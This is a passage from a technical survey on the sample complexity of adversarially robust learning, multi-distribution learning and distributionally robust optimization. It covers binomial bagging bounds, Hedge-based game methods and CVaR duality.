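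A real learner has one sample and must resample it to imitate the others. The proof must therefore show that rules trained on overlapping parts of that sample differ enough from one another.

### At most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri show this by counting failures. They start with n examples that some rule in the class gets right under every attack. They leave out each example in turn, train binomial bagging on the other n − 1, and check whether an adversary can fool the resulting vote on the example left out. They claim that the number of failures, q, is at most 60d, regardless of n or how many perturbations the adversary has.

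This bounds the risk because a test example and n − 1 training examples are n independent draws, each equally likely to be the test example. The expected robust risk after n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/n.

For each failure, the proof picks one witness, meaning a perturbation z of the left-out example that the vote gets wrong. This gives q locations, which stay fixed for the rest of the proof.

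Now run robust ERM on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the sample. Half of the subsets omit a given example, and those are exactly the ones that voted on it. If the example is a failure, at least half of these voters err at its witness, which is a quarter of all subsets. The average subset therefore produces a rule that errs at q/4 or more of the witnesses. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce rules that err at q/5 or more of them. (With a smaller share, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5), which is exactly q/4.)

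Suppose q is larger than d, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. By Sauer's lemma, the class can then produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on the q fixed locations. The subsets in that 1/16 have to share these patterns, so at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least

2ⁿ / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But a rule that errs at a witness can't have seen the corresponding example, because robust ERM gets every perturbation of its training examples right. All the subsets behind that pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and only 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Putting the two counts together gives

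2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q can't be very large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction occurs for every d once q reaches 60d.

The calculation does not depend on the number of possible perturbations, which may be infinite, because the proof needs only one witness per failure. Each witness belongs to a vote, so it stays fixed while the individual rules vary. For a single robust ERM, the witness would change with the rule, and there would be no fixed set of points to which Sauer's lemma could be applied.

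The constant in the bound is large, so with d = 10 it takes about 6,000 examples to guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 0.1. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority vote of the results. If the adversary cannot perturb the input, the argument is also a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary learning, which Hanneke first obtained in 2016.

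### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case, robust ERM may err on examples it has seen, so an error at the witness no longer implies that the example was omitted. Montasser avoids this problem with a general reduction to the realizable case, which introduces the factor log²n in the table. For 100,000 examples, that factor is about 130.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid it by changing the vote. A fixed majority discards how close the vote was, so they keep the share of rules that predict 1, average it over the different starting portions of the sample, and use a separate batch of examples to choose the cutoff above which the learner predicts 1. If R* is the lowest robust risk in the class, the learner's robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

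R* + C·( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n )

for some constant C. This covers both columns of the table, and also the cases in between. Suppose the best rule has a robust risk of 1% and the learner wants to come within another 1%. The required sample size is then proportional to R*/ε² + 1/ε = 200, where the plain agnostic bound has 1/ε² = 10,000.

### How many runs of robust ERM?

The exact form of binomial bagging needs 2ⁿ runs, so in practice a learner would sample some of the subsets. The sampled vote must be close to the full vote at every input simultaneously. This is uniform convergence again, but with the rules as the sample and the inputs as the class, so the dual dimension d* now affects the number of runs instead of the number of examples. Montasser's realizable learner needs about d* + log(1/δ) runs.

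A learner that knows the class only through the answers of robust ERM can need a number of runs exponential in d. Montasser proved that for every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner fails if it makes fewer than d* runs. With probability at least 1/3, its robust risk exceeds 1/5, although some rule in the class has zero robust risk. For d = 10, 2,046 runs can be too few, however large the sample. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three ERM rules achieves the optimal rate.

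The smallest case, with d = 1 and d* = 3, shows where the difficulty comes from. The class has many rules, and the learner has run twice, returning rules 1 and 2. The adversary can move a positive example to location P and a negative example to location Q.

| | Label at P | Label at Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rule 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Every other rule | +1 | −1 |

The right answer is +1 at P and −1 at Q. Neither returned rule distinguishes the two locations, and the construction shuffles their names, so the learner has to guess which is which. A third rule would solve this, because the majority of rules 1, 2 and 3 is right at both. For larger d the construction contains such a pair of locations for any d* − 1 rules the learner might obtain. More data doesn't help, because the class is so large that the sample leaves many candidates for the perfect rule, and because test inputs mostly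 come from regions with no sample points.

How much this matters depends on the class. For linear rules, d* equals d, and for feedforward networks with threshold units, it is at most polynomial in d. The runs are also independent, so a learner can do them in parallel, which isn't possible with boosting.

For some classes, the learner can replace its majority vote with a single rule from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri show this for classes with a finite projection number k. In such a class, for any finite collection of rules, some rule in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. A proper learner then needs about (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

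### One class and one adversary

The bounds so far hold for every adversary, but the number of examples needed against a particular one can be much smaller. For example, linear rules on infinitely many features have infinite VC dimension. Yet if the adversary can alter all but ten of the features, a learner that uses only those ten needs a number of examples proportional to ten. This raises the question of which pairs of a class and a perturbation map U can be learned, and from how many examples.

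Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found that a learner may need to know more about U than the perturbations of the training examples. Adversarial training, bagged robust ERMs and the boosting learner of 2019 use only those perturbations. The 2022 paper calls such learners local and gives an example where all of them fail. The example has many pairs of points, one positive and one negative, with a location halfway between them. Every rule in the class labels the positive and negative points correctly, and the class includes every possible labelling of the halfway locations. For each pair, a coin flip has decided whether the adversary can move the positive point or the negative point to the middle.

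A learner who knows U needs no data, since it can give each middle location the label of the point that can be perturbed to it. A local learner knows the outcome of the coin flip only for pairs in its sample, and must guess the rest. If there are three times as many pairs as examples, its expected robust risk is at least 1/6. The class has infinite VC dimension, so this bound doesn't contradict the success of bagging.

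To find the best learner for a given class and U, Montasser and colleagues construct what they call the global one-inclusion graph. Its nodes are all the data sets of n labelled examples that some rule in the class gets right under every attack. An edge joins two data sets if they share all but one example, and the two examples that differ have opposite labels and some perturbed version z in common. A learner who has seen the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z can't know which of the two data sets is real. The label it chooses favours one of them, and we can draw this choice as an arrow along the edge.

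A learner's behaviour therefore amounts to a choice of arrows. If an example gives a data set at least one outgoing arrow, the learner can fail on that example after training on the others. The best learner chooses the arrows so that no data set has many such examples. After 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples.

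The graph also defines a dimension, D. It is the largest n for which the graph has some finite part where, however the arrows are chosen, some data set has arrows pointing away from it because of at least a third of its examples. The class is robustly learnable against this adversary exactly when D is finite. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is at least proportional to D/ε and exceeds that by at most logarithmic factors, plus the usual log(1/δ)/ε. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, the graph has no edges for n above 1, and D is at most 1 even for the class of all rules.

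Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that D is at most a constant times the VC dimension, and Montasser proved this in 2026. D is awkward to compute because it involves every possible choice of arrows on a graph that may be infinite. Montasser and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler measure, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every example in every data set at least one edge. Without an adversary, this measure is exactly the VC dimension. Their conjecture that it determines the number of examples needed with an adversary is still open.

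### Learning with some tolerance

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential bound was to compare the learner's robust risk under perturbations up to a distance r with the best rule's robust risk at the larger distance (1 + γ)r. This slightly weaker guarantee gives up very little if a designer has no strong reason to prefer a radius of 0.10 to one of 0.11.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, showed that a single run of robust ERM is then enough if the learner smooths the result. The learner runs robust ERM at the larger radius, then labels each test input by the majority of the resulting rule's labels in a small ball of radius γr around that input. The rules that made robust ERM fail in the earlier construction were wrong only at isolated locations, and smoothing corrects those errors.

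The same idea explains the general proof. If the smoothed rule errs somewhere within r of an example, the original rule must err on more than half of a small ball, and that small ball fills a definite share of the large one. A finite set of well-chosen points inside the large ball is certain to catch such a mistake, so the adversary might as well have only finitely many options. The price is the logarithm of their number. In N coordinates, with Euclidean distance, the realizable sample size is of order

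(d·(log d + N·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε

up to further logarithms. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers and γ = 0.1, the term N·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

Montasser's bound avoids this term without requiring tolerance. Tolerance still makes learning simpler, because one run of robust ERM replaces about d* runs and the output is a smoothed version of a single rule. But Ashtiani and colleagues show that some classes of VC dimension 1 can't be learned by any proper learner, even with tolerance.

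### Distributions on which robustness costs more

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved the claim in its title for particular distributions. The 2026 theorems do not refute that result, because their bounds concern the hardest distribution for each class.

Their main example is the pair of Gaussian clusters in N dimensions that Yin and colleagues cite. Each coordinate of an input is the sum of a signal of typical size 1, whose sign depends on the label, and noise proportional to N^(1/4). With 10,000 coordinates, the noise may be about ten times the signal. A single training example is still enough, with high probability, for an error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies that example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear rule. The noise largely cancels when the rule sums over the coordinates.

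This fails against an adversary who can shift every coordinate by up to r. The attack lowers the rule's total by r times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise in the weights makes that sum larger. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each weight falls to about N^(1/4)/√n. While the noise still dominates, the attack removes about r·N·N^(1/4)/√n from a total of about N, so the rule works only once n exceeds a constant times r²·√N. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for r up to 1/4, and that every learner needs at least about r²·√N/log N. With fewer, the expected robust error is almost 1/2, about the same as for a rule that always gives the same answer.

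Linear rules through the origin have VC dimension N, so on the hardest distributions, learning them takes a number of examples proportional to N even without an adversary. By the 2026 bounds, an adversary raises this number by at most a constant factor. On the Gaussian clusters, which are an easy distribution, an adversary raises the number of examples needed from one to about √N, which is still far below N.

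Robustness doesn't always require more examples, even on easy distributions. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, each only slightly more likely than not to match the label's pattern. Linear rules again need many more examples under attack. But a rule that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. The MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and such a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose images are in colour, it made no significant difference.

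### The gap in neural networks

The CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy on attacked test images, the best published figure in 2018, comes from the same paper. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it had learned to classify images without learning to withstand attacks. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

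Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust risk into two parts: how often an attack can change the prediction, and how often the prediction is wrong without an attack. Measuring the first part requires no labels. They prove that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in Schmidt's setting can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they used this approach to improve robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the performance gap between a robust model and a standard one.

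Training for longer can also do harm. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually keep their test accuracy when training continues long after they fit the data. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that when adversarially trained networks overfit the training set, their robust test performance fell greatly on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This is now called robust overfitting. They tried several remedies, including regularization and data augmentation, but none alone did significantly better than stopping early.

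Robust overfitting isn't inevitable in principle. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that large enough networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still have low robust test error, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough. It also finds that some gap between robust training and test error is unavoidable. The proof shows that such networks exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

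I would be careful about using the 2026 theorems to explain the failures of adversarial training when the class is a large neural network, even though robust ERM is the idealized form of adversarial training and a vote fixes robust ERM's failures.

If a network can fit every possible labelling of its training set, its VC dimension is at least the size of that set, so a bound of 60d/n is at least 60 and gives no useful guarantee. The theorems therefore don't answer the question that *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) raised about such models, whether more data alone would let robust ones catch up with standard ones. Both proofs also need rules that withstand every attack on the examples they were trained on, but adversarial training only approximates robust ERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether combining several adversarially trained networks, as in binomial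 bagging, reduces robust overfitting.

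## How many examples does it take to do well on each of several distributions?

A learner needs about (d + k)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to do well on each of k distributions if it can choose which distribution to sample from and can randomize its predictions. Learning from a single distribution takes about d/ε² examples, so each additional distribution adds only about 1/ε² more, rather than another d/ε².

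### The benchmark

The adversary of the last section altered inputs one at a time. In multi-distribution learning it picks one of k unknown distributions, and the learner can draw labelled examples from any of them. The distributions might be the patients of 50 hospitals that want to share one diagnostic rule. As before, the worst-case risk of the learner's output should, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of the lowest that any one rule in the class attains. If L(h, i) is the expected loss of rule h on distribution i, that benchmark is

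OPT = min over h in H of [ max over i of L(h, i) ]

A learner can meet this benchmark while doing poorly on easy distributions. If every rule errs on 40% of the patients at one hospital, OPT is at least 40%, and the learner meets its target even if it also errs on 40% of the patients at every other hospital.

The simplest method draws equally many examples from each distribution and picks the rule with the lowest measured worst-case risk. By the earlier union-bound argument, this takes about dk/ε² examples. With d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is 2,000,000, whereas (d + k)/ε² is 60,000. One hospital on its own would need 40,000. (All these figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only how the costs scale.)

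The learner gets this saving only if it decides where to sample as it goes. *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) gives a lower bound of order dk/ε² for data collected in advance. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) has a construction that shows why collecting data in advance wastes examples. In a simplified version with 100 distributions, 89 take 10 examples each to learn, ten take 100 each, and one takes 1,000. The learner doesn't know which is which, and it can't learn anything about one distribution from another's examples.

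| Rounds of sampling | Plan | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 from each | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 from each, then 1,000 from the one still unlearned | 11,000 |
| 3 | 10 from each, 100 from each of the 11 still unlearned, then 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

In the realizable case, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that about log k rounds are needed for the full saving, but three rounds already reduce the number of examples from dk/ε to about (d√k + k)/ε.

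### Removing what is already learned

Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced the problem in 2017 under the name collaborative PAC learning, and solved the realizable case. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, summarize the 2017 method, which works by elimination. The learner pools the distributions in equal shares and finds a rule with error at most ε/4 on the pool. At most half of the distributions can then have an error above ε/2, since otherwise the average would exceed ε/4. The learner runs a short test on each distribution, assigns the rule to those where it does well, removes them, and repeats with the rest.

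Fifty distributions require at most six rounds. Each round uses about d/ε examples for learning and k/ε for testing, so the total is (d + k)/ε, or 3,000 in the running example, up to logarithmic factors.

This produces up to six rules, each for a different group of hospitals. To get a single rule, the learner can instead keep all the distributions, raise the weight of those on which the latest rule did badly, and take a majority vote of the rules at the end. Suppose that on every distribution, two thirds of the rules have an error of at most 1%. The vote errs on an input only if at least half of all the rules err, and then at least a quarter of the accurate two thirds must be wrong. Each accurate rule errs on at most 1% of inputs, so this can happen on at most 4% of inputs.

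Both steps fail when no rule is perfect. A rule whose average error is well above zero can have a much higher error on some of the distributions, as with the clinic's two populations. A majority vote of rules that are each wrong on 30% of inputs can be wrong on as many as 60%.

### A game between weights and rules

For the agnostic case, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao proposed in 2022 to treat learning as a zero-sum game. The adversary chooses weights w for the k distributions. The learner chooses a rule, and its loss L(h, w) is the weighted average of the rule's k losses. The learner may also choose a mixture p, which draws a rule at random for each new input. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that

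min over p of [ max over w of L(p, w) ] = max over w of [ min over h of L(h, w) ]

On the left, the adversary chooses the weights after seeing the learner's mixture, while on the right, the learner chooses a rule after seeing the weights. By the theorem, moving second gives no advantage when the other player may mix.

Take a class with two rules and two distributions:

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Worst |
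|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rule 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin between them | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

No mixture can do better than 0.3, because each rule's loss, averaged equally over the distributions, is 0.3. OPT is defined for a single rule, so it is 0.5 here, and the coin flip beats it by 0.2. Randomizing doesn't help with the clinic's rules A and B from the first section. B alone is best there, because any share given to A raises the error on the second population.

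The learner can approximate the solution by playing the game repeatedly, with a reweighting method called Hedge in the adversary's role. All weights start equal, and each round has three steps:

1. Fit a rule to the distributions, mixed according to their current weights, by ERM.
2. Estimate the rule's loss on each distribution.
3. Multiply each distribution's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

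After T rounds, the learner outputs a mixture that gives equal probability to the rule from each round. In the example, the two rules tie when the distributions have equal weights. If the learner starts with rule 1, that rule's high loss on distribution 2 raises the distribution's weight, and rule 2 becomes the better choice. Rule 2's losses then restore the equal weights. The rules alternate, so the mixture approaches the fair coin.

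In general, Hedge guarantees that the mixture's loss on any one distribution exceeds the average of the T weighted losses by at most 2√(ln k / T), for a suitable step size. Each weighted loss is at most OPT plus the error in fitting, since the best single rule has a loss of at most OPT under any weights. The mixture's worst-case risk is therefore at most

OPT + fitting error + 2√(ln k / T)

For k = 50, bringing the last term down to 0.05 takes about 6,260 rounds.

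If every round needs new data, the total number of examples grows as (d + k)/ε⁴, because each round uses about (d + k)/ε² examples and the number of rounds grows as 1/ε². In the running example, the total is 24,000,000 examples, twelve times as many as the simplest method uses.

### The 2023 open problem and its two solutions

In 2023, Awasthi and colleagues asked whether (d + k)/ε² was achievable for classes of VC dimension d, up to logarithms. For finite classes, the 2022 paper had already reached the corresponding (log|H| + k)/ε². For infinite ones, the known methods either kept a term with dk or paid 1/ε⁴:

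| | Leading terms | d = 100, k = 50, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from each | dk/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022 | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 160,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2023 | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Best possible | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 |

The difficulty was finding one rule that does well on all the distributions. Awasthi and colleagues could already achieve the conjectured bound when the learner may give each distribution its own rule. They also showed why the standard proof technique falls short. Such proofs usually bound each player's performance separately, whatever the other does, but an adversary who fixes a sequence of distributions in advance can force a learner that fits each new rule to past data to use about dk/ε² examples. A better proof has to account for how the reweighting adversary behaves.

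Two solutions appeared independently in December 2023. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan et al., 2023) keeps the game but reuses the data. For ERM to be accurate under every weighting that arises, the learner needs about w·(d + k)/ε² examples from a distribution with weight w. It therefore keeps all its examples and draws more only when some weight has at least doubled. The total is about (d + k)/ε² times the sum of the highest weights the distributions reach.

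If every distribution's weight came close to 1 at some point, that sum would be close to k and the saving would disappear. Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum grows only logarithmically. The easiest part of the proof concerns distributions whose weight ever reaches 1/4. A weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time, and the game lasts about log(k)/ε² rounds, so only about log k distributions can ever reach 1/4. Smaller weights need a more careful count, which groups distributions whose weights rise together.

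Step 2 of each round still uses fresh examples. It draws only one from each distribution that has never had more than average weight, and proportionally more from the others. Estimates from so few examples are very noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of rounds. In total, Step 2 adds about k/ε² examples.

Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reduces the number of rounds instead. If a rule's losses on the k distributions lie within a range of width B, the number of rounds needed is proportional to B². Peng narrows the range by running the whole method inside each round at the coarser accuracy √ε. The method needs (d + k)/ε⁴ examples for accuracy ε, so the coarse run needs only (d + k)/ε², no more than the round already uses. The coarse run keeps every loss below OPT + √ε, and a filter that removes unbalanced rules lets the proof treat any loss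 below OPT − √ε as equal to that value. The range is then 2√ε, so about 1/ε rounds are enough and the total falls to (d + k)/ε³. Running this improved method inside each round lowers the exponent from 3 to 8/3, and repeating the step lowers it to 5/2 and so on towards 2.

Peng's bound exceeds the optimal sample complexity by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε, while Zhang and colleagues' bound exceeds it by only logarithmic factors. Their method also needs only empirical risk minimization (ERM) over the class, whereas Peng's takes exponential time even when ERM is fast.

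Neither result gives a practical method. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants in their algorithm to make the proof work, and with the numbers above and δ = 0.05 it draws more than 30 trillion examples in its first round. The logarithmic factors are also unsettled. Awasthi and colleagues suspected that the number of examples required includes a term d·log k. Without such a term, adding distributions would barely increase the total when d is large. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) still describes the rates for infinite classes as nearly optimal.

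Later work refined the result. Zhang and Zhou proved a bound of (d + k)(OPT + ε)/ε², up to logarithms, which covers the realizable and agnostic cases and everything between them. In the running example, an OPT of 5% reduces the number of examples needed from 60,000 to 6,000. Haghtalab and colleagues showed that about √k rounds of sampling are enough for the optimal agnostic rate, however small ε is. They also proved that reducing the number of rounds until it grows more slowly than any power of k would take a fundamentally different technique.

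### The price of a single deterministic rule

A randomized rule may give two identical patients different diagnoses. Choosing one rule at random and using it for everyone avoids this but loses the guarantee. In the two-rule example, whichever rule is chosen has an error of 0.5 on one of the distributions.

*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Each of k distributions consists of a single input, always with label 1, and each of k rules is wrong on a different one of these inputs and right on the rest. With k = 50, choosing a rule uniformly at random for each prediction gives a 2% error rate on every distribution, but any single rule is always wrong on one of them.

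Zhang and colleagues proved that requiring the learner to output one deterministic rule from the class can eliminate the whole saving in examples. They construct a class, a loss function and k distributions for which any such learner needs at least dk/(240,000·ε²) examples. A mixture can contain many rules that each do badly on a different distribution, because averaging with the other rules limits the effect of each failure, but a single rule has to do well on every distribution.

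The remaining option is a deterministic rule from outside the class, such as a majority vote. In the example with 50 inputs, a majority vote is right on every input. But Larsen and colleagues show that finding a good deterministic rule is computationally hard in general, assuming BPP ≠ NP. BPP is the set of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, so the assumption is that such algorithms can't solve every problem in NP.

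The proof uses pairs of distributions that give the same inputs opposite labels. There are three inputs, and for every two of them, one distribution labels both +1 and another labels both −1, which makes six distributions. A deterministic rule has an error of 50% on both distributions of a pair only if it gives the two inputs different labels. With three inputs and two labels, some two inputs must share a label, so the rule is always wrong on one of the six distributions. Flipping a coin for each input gives an error of 50% on all six and takes no computation.

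With larger groups of inputs, a deterministic rule matches the coin only if it splits every group evenly. Finding such a split is called discrepancy minimization. Charikar and colleagues proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a perfect split exists or every split is badly uneven for some group. A fast learner that outputs a deterministic rule could tell these cases apart. This hardness result applies to any class, such as linear rules, for which it is easy to find a large set of inputs that the class can label in every way. It holds even if ERM is fast and the learner knows all the distributions exactly, so more data wouldn't help.

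The construction relies on distributions that disagree about the label of the same input. If the probability of each label given the input is the same in every distribution, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently convert a mixture into a deterministic rule. The learner makes the mixture's random choice once for each possible input and keeps the result. When no single input is very likely, these choices average out, and the error on each distribution is close to the mixture's. The learner uses extra samples, about k/ε² up to logarithms, to find the inputs that are common enough to prevent this averaging. The proof requires a finite set of possible inputs, which any computer representation satisfies.

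Larsen and colleagues left open whether deterministic rules need more examples than randomized ones when computation is unlimited and the method accesses the class only through ERM. Results on related problems differ. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within each of many groups. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that deterministic predictors can achieve it with the optimal number of examples. The best earlier deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε³ for randomized ones. But for a weaker requirement, *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that deterministic predictors need polynomially more examples than randomized ones, unless the number of groups is exponentially large in 1/ε.

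### Noisy labels and the cost of checking

Real labels usually contain some errors, but they are rarely arbitrary. Suppose that one rule f* in the class is the best possible for every distribution, and that each label contradicts f* with probability 1/4, whatever the input. With a single distribution, ERM then needs only about d/ε examples, as in the realizable case. A rule and f* make the same errors wherever they agree, so comparing them depends only on the inputs where they differ. At this noise level, a rule whose error is ε above the optimum differs from f* on a 2ε fraction of the inputs.

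One might therefore hope to learn k distributions from (d + k)/ε examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this is impossible. The number of examples needed is at least of order

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

In the running example, the hoped-for figure is 3,000 and this one is 22,000, of which 20,000 is k/ε². The smaller term in the minimum is d/ε only when d is below 1/ε, and then the learner can do no better than to learn each distribution separately. (The theorem as stated requires both d and 1/ε to exceed 40 million, so again the figures only illustrate the scaling.)

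The extra examples are needed to check a rule's error. Suppose first that there is a single distribution and we want to decide whether a given rule f has error close to the optimal 25% or at least 25% + ε. Measuring the error directly takes about 1/ε² examples, because the noise makes even a perfect rule's measured error fluctuate. Alternatively, we can learn an approximation to f* from about d/ε examples and compare f with it, which takes only about 1/ε more.

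Hanashiro and colleagues show that no test needs substantially fewer examples than the better of these two. For example, let d = 10 and ε = 0.01. One common input has probability 0.8, and 100 rare inputs have probability 0.002 each. Either f* labels everything 0, or it labels ten randomly chosen rare inputs 1. The rule being tested labels everything 0. In the second case it errs on those ten inputs with probability 3/4 instead of 1/4, which raises its error by 10 × 0.002 × 1/2 = 0.01.

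A tester can look at the overall share of 1s, but telling 25% from 26% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. It can also look for individual inputs that are labelled 1 too often. With 1,000 examples, which is d/ε, each rare input occurs only twice on average, and a quarter of the labels are wrong even so. With far fewer examples, hardly any rare input occurs often enough for the tester to notice an excess of 1s.

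Suppose there are k such distributions, each with its own inputs, and at most one of them contains the ten changed labels. Any of them could contain the changes, so the tester must run a full test on each. The class still has VC dimension d, because f* assigns the label 1 to at most d inputs in total. The k tests therefore take about k · min(1/ε², d/ε) examples.

The last step uses a learner to run the tests. A multi-distribution learner outputs a near-optimal rule for each distribution, and a tester can compare these rules with the ones under test using only about 1/ε more examples per distribution. If learning needed far fewer examples than the k tests, this procedure would complete the tests with fewer examples than they require, which is a contradiction.

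The two standard cases need the same checking, but it adds no extra term to their bounds. When some rule is perfect, a single mistake is evidence against a candidate, so a test takes only about 1/ε examples. In the agnostic case, the overall bound already contains a k/ε² term, which covers the checking.

When the noise rates are known, Hanashiro and colleagues match their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They adapt the 2017 elimination method and switch to learning each distribution separately when that takes fewer examples. Their learner may give each distribution its own rule. The lower bound also applies to a learner that must use the same rule everywhere, since it could output that rule k times, but whether such a learner can match the bound is an open question.

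The learner needs still more examples if the noise varies from input to input and it must come within ε of each distribution's own unknown optimum. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this takes at least about k√d/ε examples. In their construction, 1s are equally common overall whether or not the all-0 rule is near-optimal, so only repeated draws of the same rare input help to test whether it is. With d equally likely rare inputs, the first repeat takes about √d draws from among them, and each such draw takes about 1/ε examples. They don't know whether the number of examples needed grows with √d or with d. If it grows with d, sharing data between the distributions would save almost nothing.

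## Can a rule be protected against every distribution near the training data?

A learner with data from only one distribution can protect a rule against every distribution in a ball around that distribution. The number of examples needed depends on how common rare events can become within the ball. For some balls, the number is of the same order as in ordinary learning. For others, it grows exponentially as the target accuracy ε shrinks, and for a few, no number of examples is enough.

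### Balls of reweighted data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst-case risk over a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution P, which contains every distribution Q within distance ρ of P. In multi-distribution learning, the learner could draw examples from each of k distributions, but here the ball contains infinitely many and the learner can sample only from P.

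An f-divergence measures distance by how strongly Q reweights P. If Q multiplies the probability of x by L(x), the divergence is the average of f(L) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when Q equals P. The table compares three common choices of f, all with ρ = 0.5. The third column uses ten cases that are equally likely under P, eight with a loss of 0, one with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 2. Their average loss under P is 0.3.

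| Divergence | f(t) | Largest average of the ten losses | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | abs(t − 1)/2 | 1.3 | 50% |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t·ln t − t + 1 | 1.09 | 5.1% |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)²/2 | 0.94 | 0.1% |

A radius of 0.5 allows different shifts under different divergences. Under total variation, the adversary can move half of the total probability onto the worst case, raising its share from 10% to 60%. Chi-square heavily penalizes multiplying a case's probability by a large factor, so the worst case's share rises only to about 37%.

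### The worst fifth

The simplest ball only caps the factor L at 1/α. With α = 20%, no case can become more than five times as likely. In the example, the adversary raises the probability of each of the two cases with positive loss from 10% to 50%, and the average loss becomes 1.5. This is the average loss over the worst fifth of cases, a quantity from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

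In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population. The learner doesn't need to know which subgroup that is or have a record of who belongs to it.

The criterion can change which rule the learner chooses. The rule above has an average loss of 0.3 over all ten cases and 1.5 over its worst fifth. A rule with a loss of 0.5 on every case has a higher overall average but a lower average over its worst fifth.

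### Replacing the supremum with one or two numbers

The learner can't check every distribution in a ball one at a time. Duality avoids this by giving the adversary prices to pay instead of constraints to obey. Take any number η and any λ ≥ 0. Since L averages 1 under P, and f(L) averages at most ρ,

E_Q[loss] = η + E_P[L·(loss − η)] ≤ η + λρ + E_P[L·(loss − η) − λ·f(L)]

The adversary can do no better than choose the most profitable factor t for each case separately. So the worst-case risk is at most

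min over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η + λρ + E_P[ max over t ≥ 0 of (t·(loss − η) − λ·f(t)) ] }

λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on divergence, and η is the multiplier for the constraint that total probability equals one. Duchi and Namkoong use Shapiro's result that the two sides are equal.

For CVaR, the best factor is 1/α when the loss exceeds η and 0 when it is below, and λ disappears:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E_P[max(loss − η, 0)]/α }

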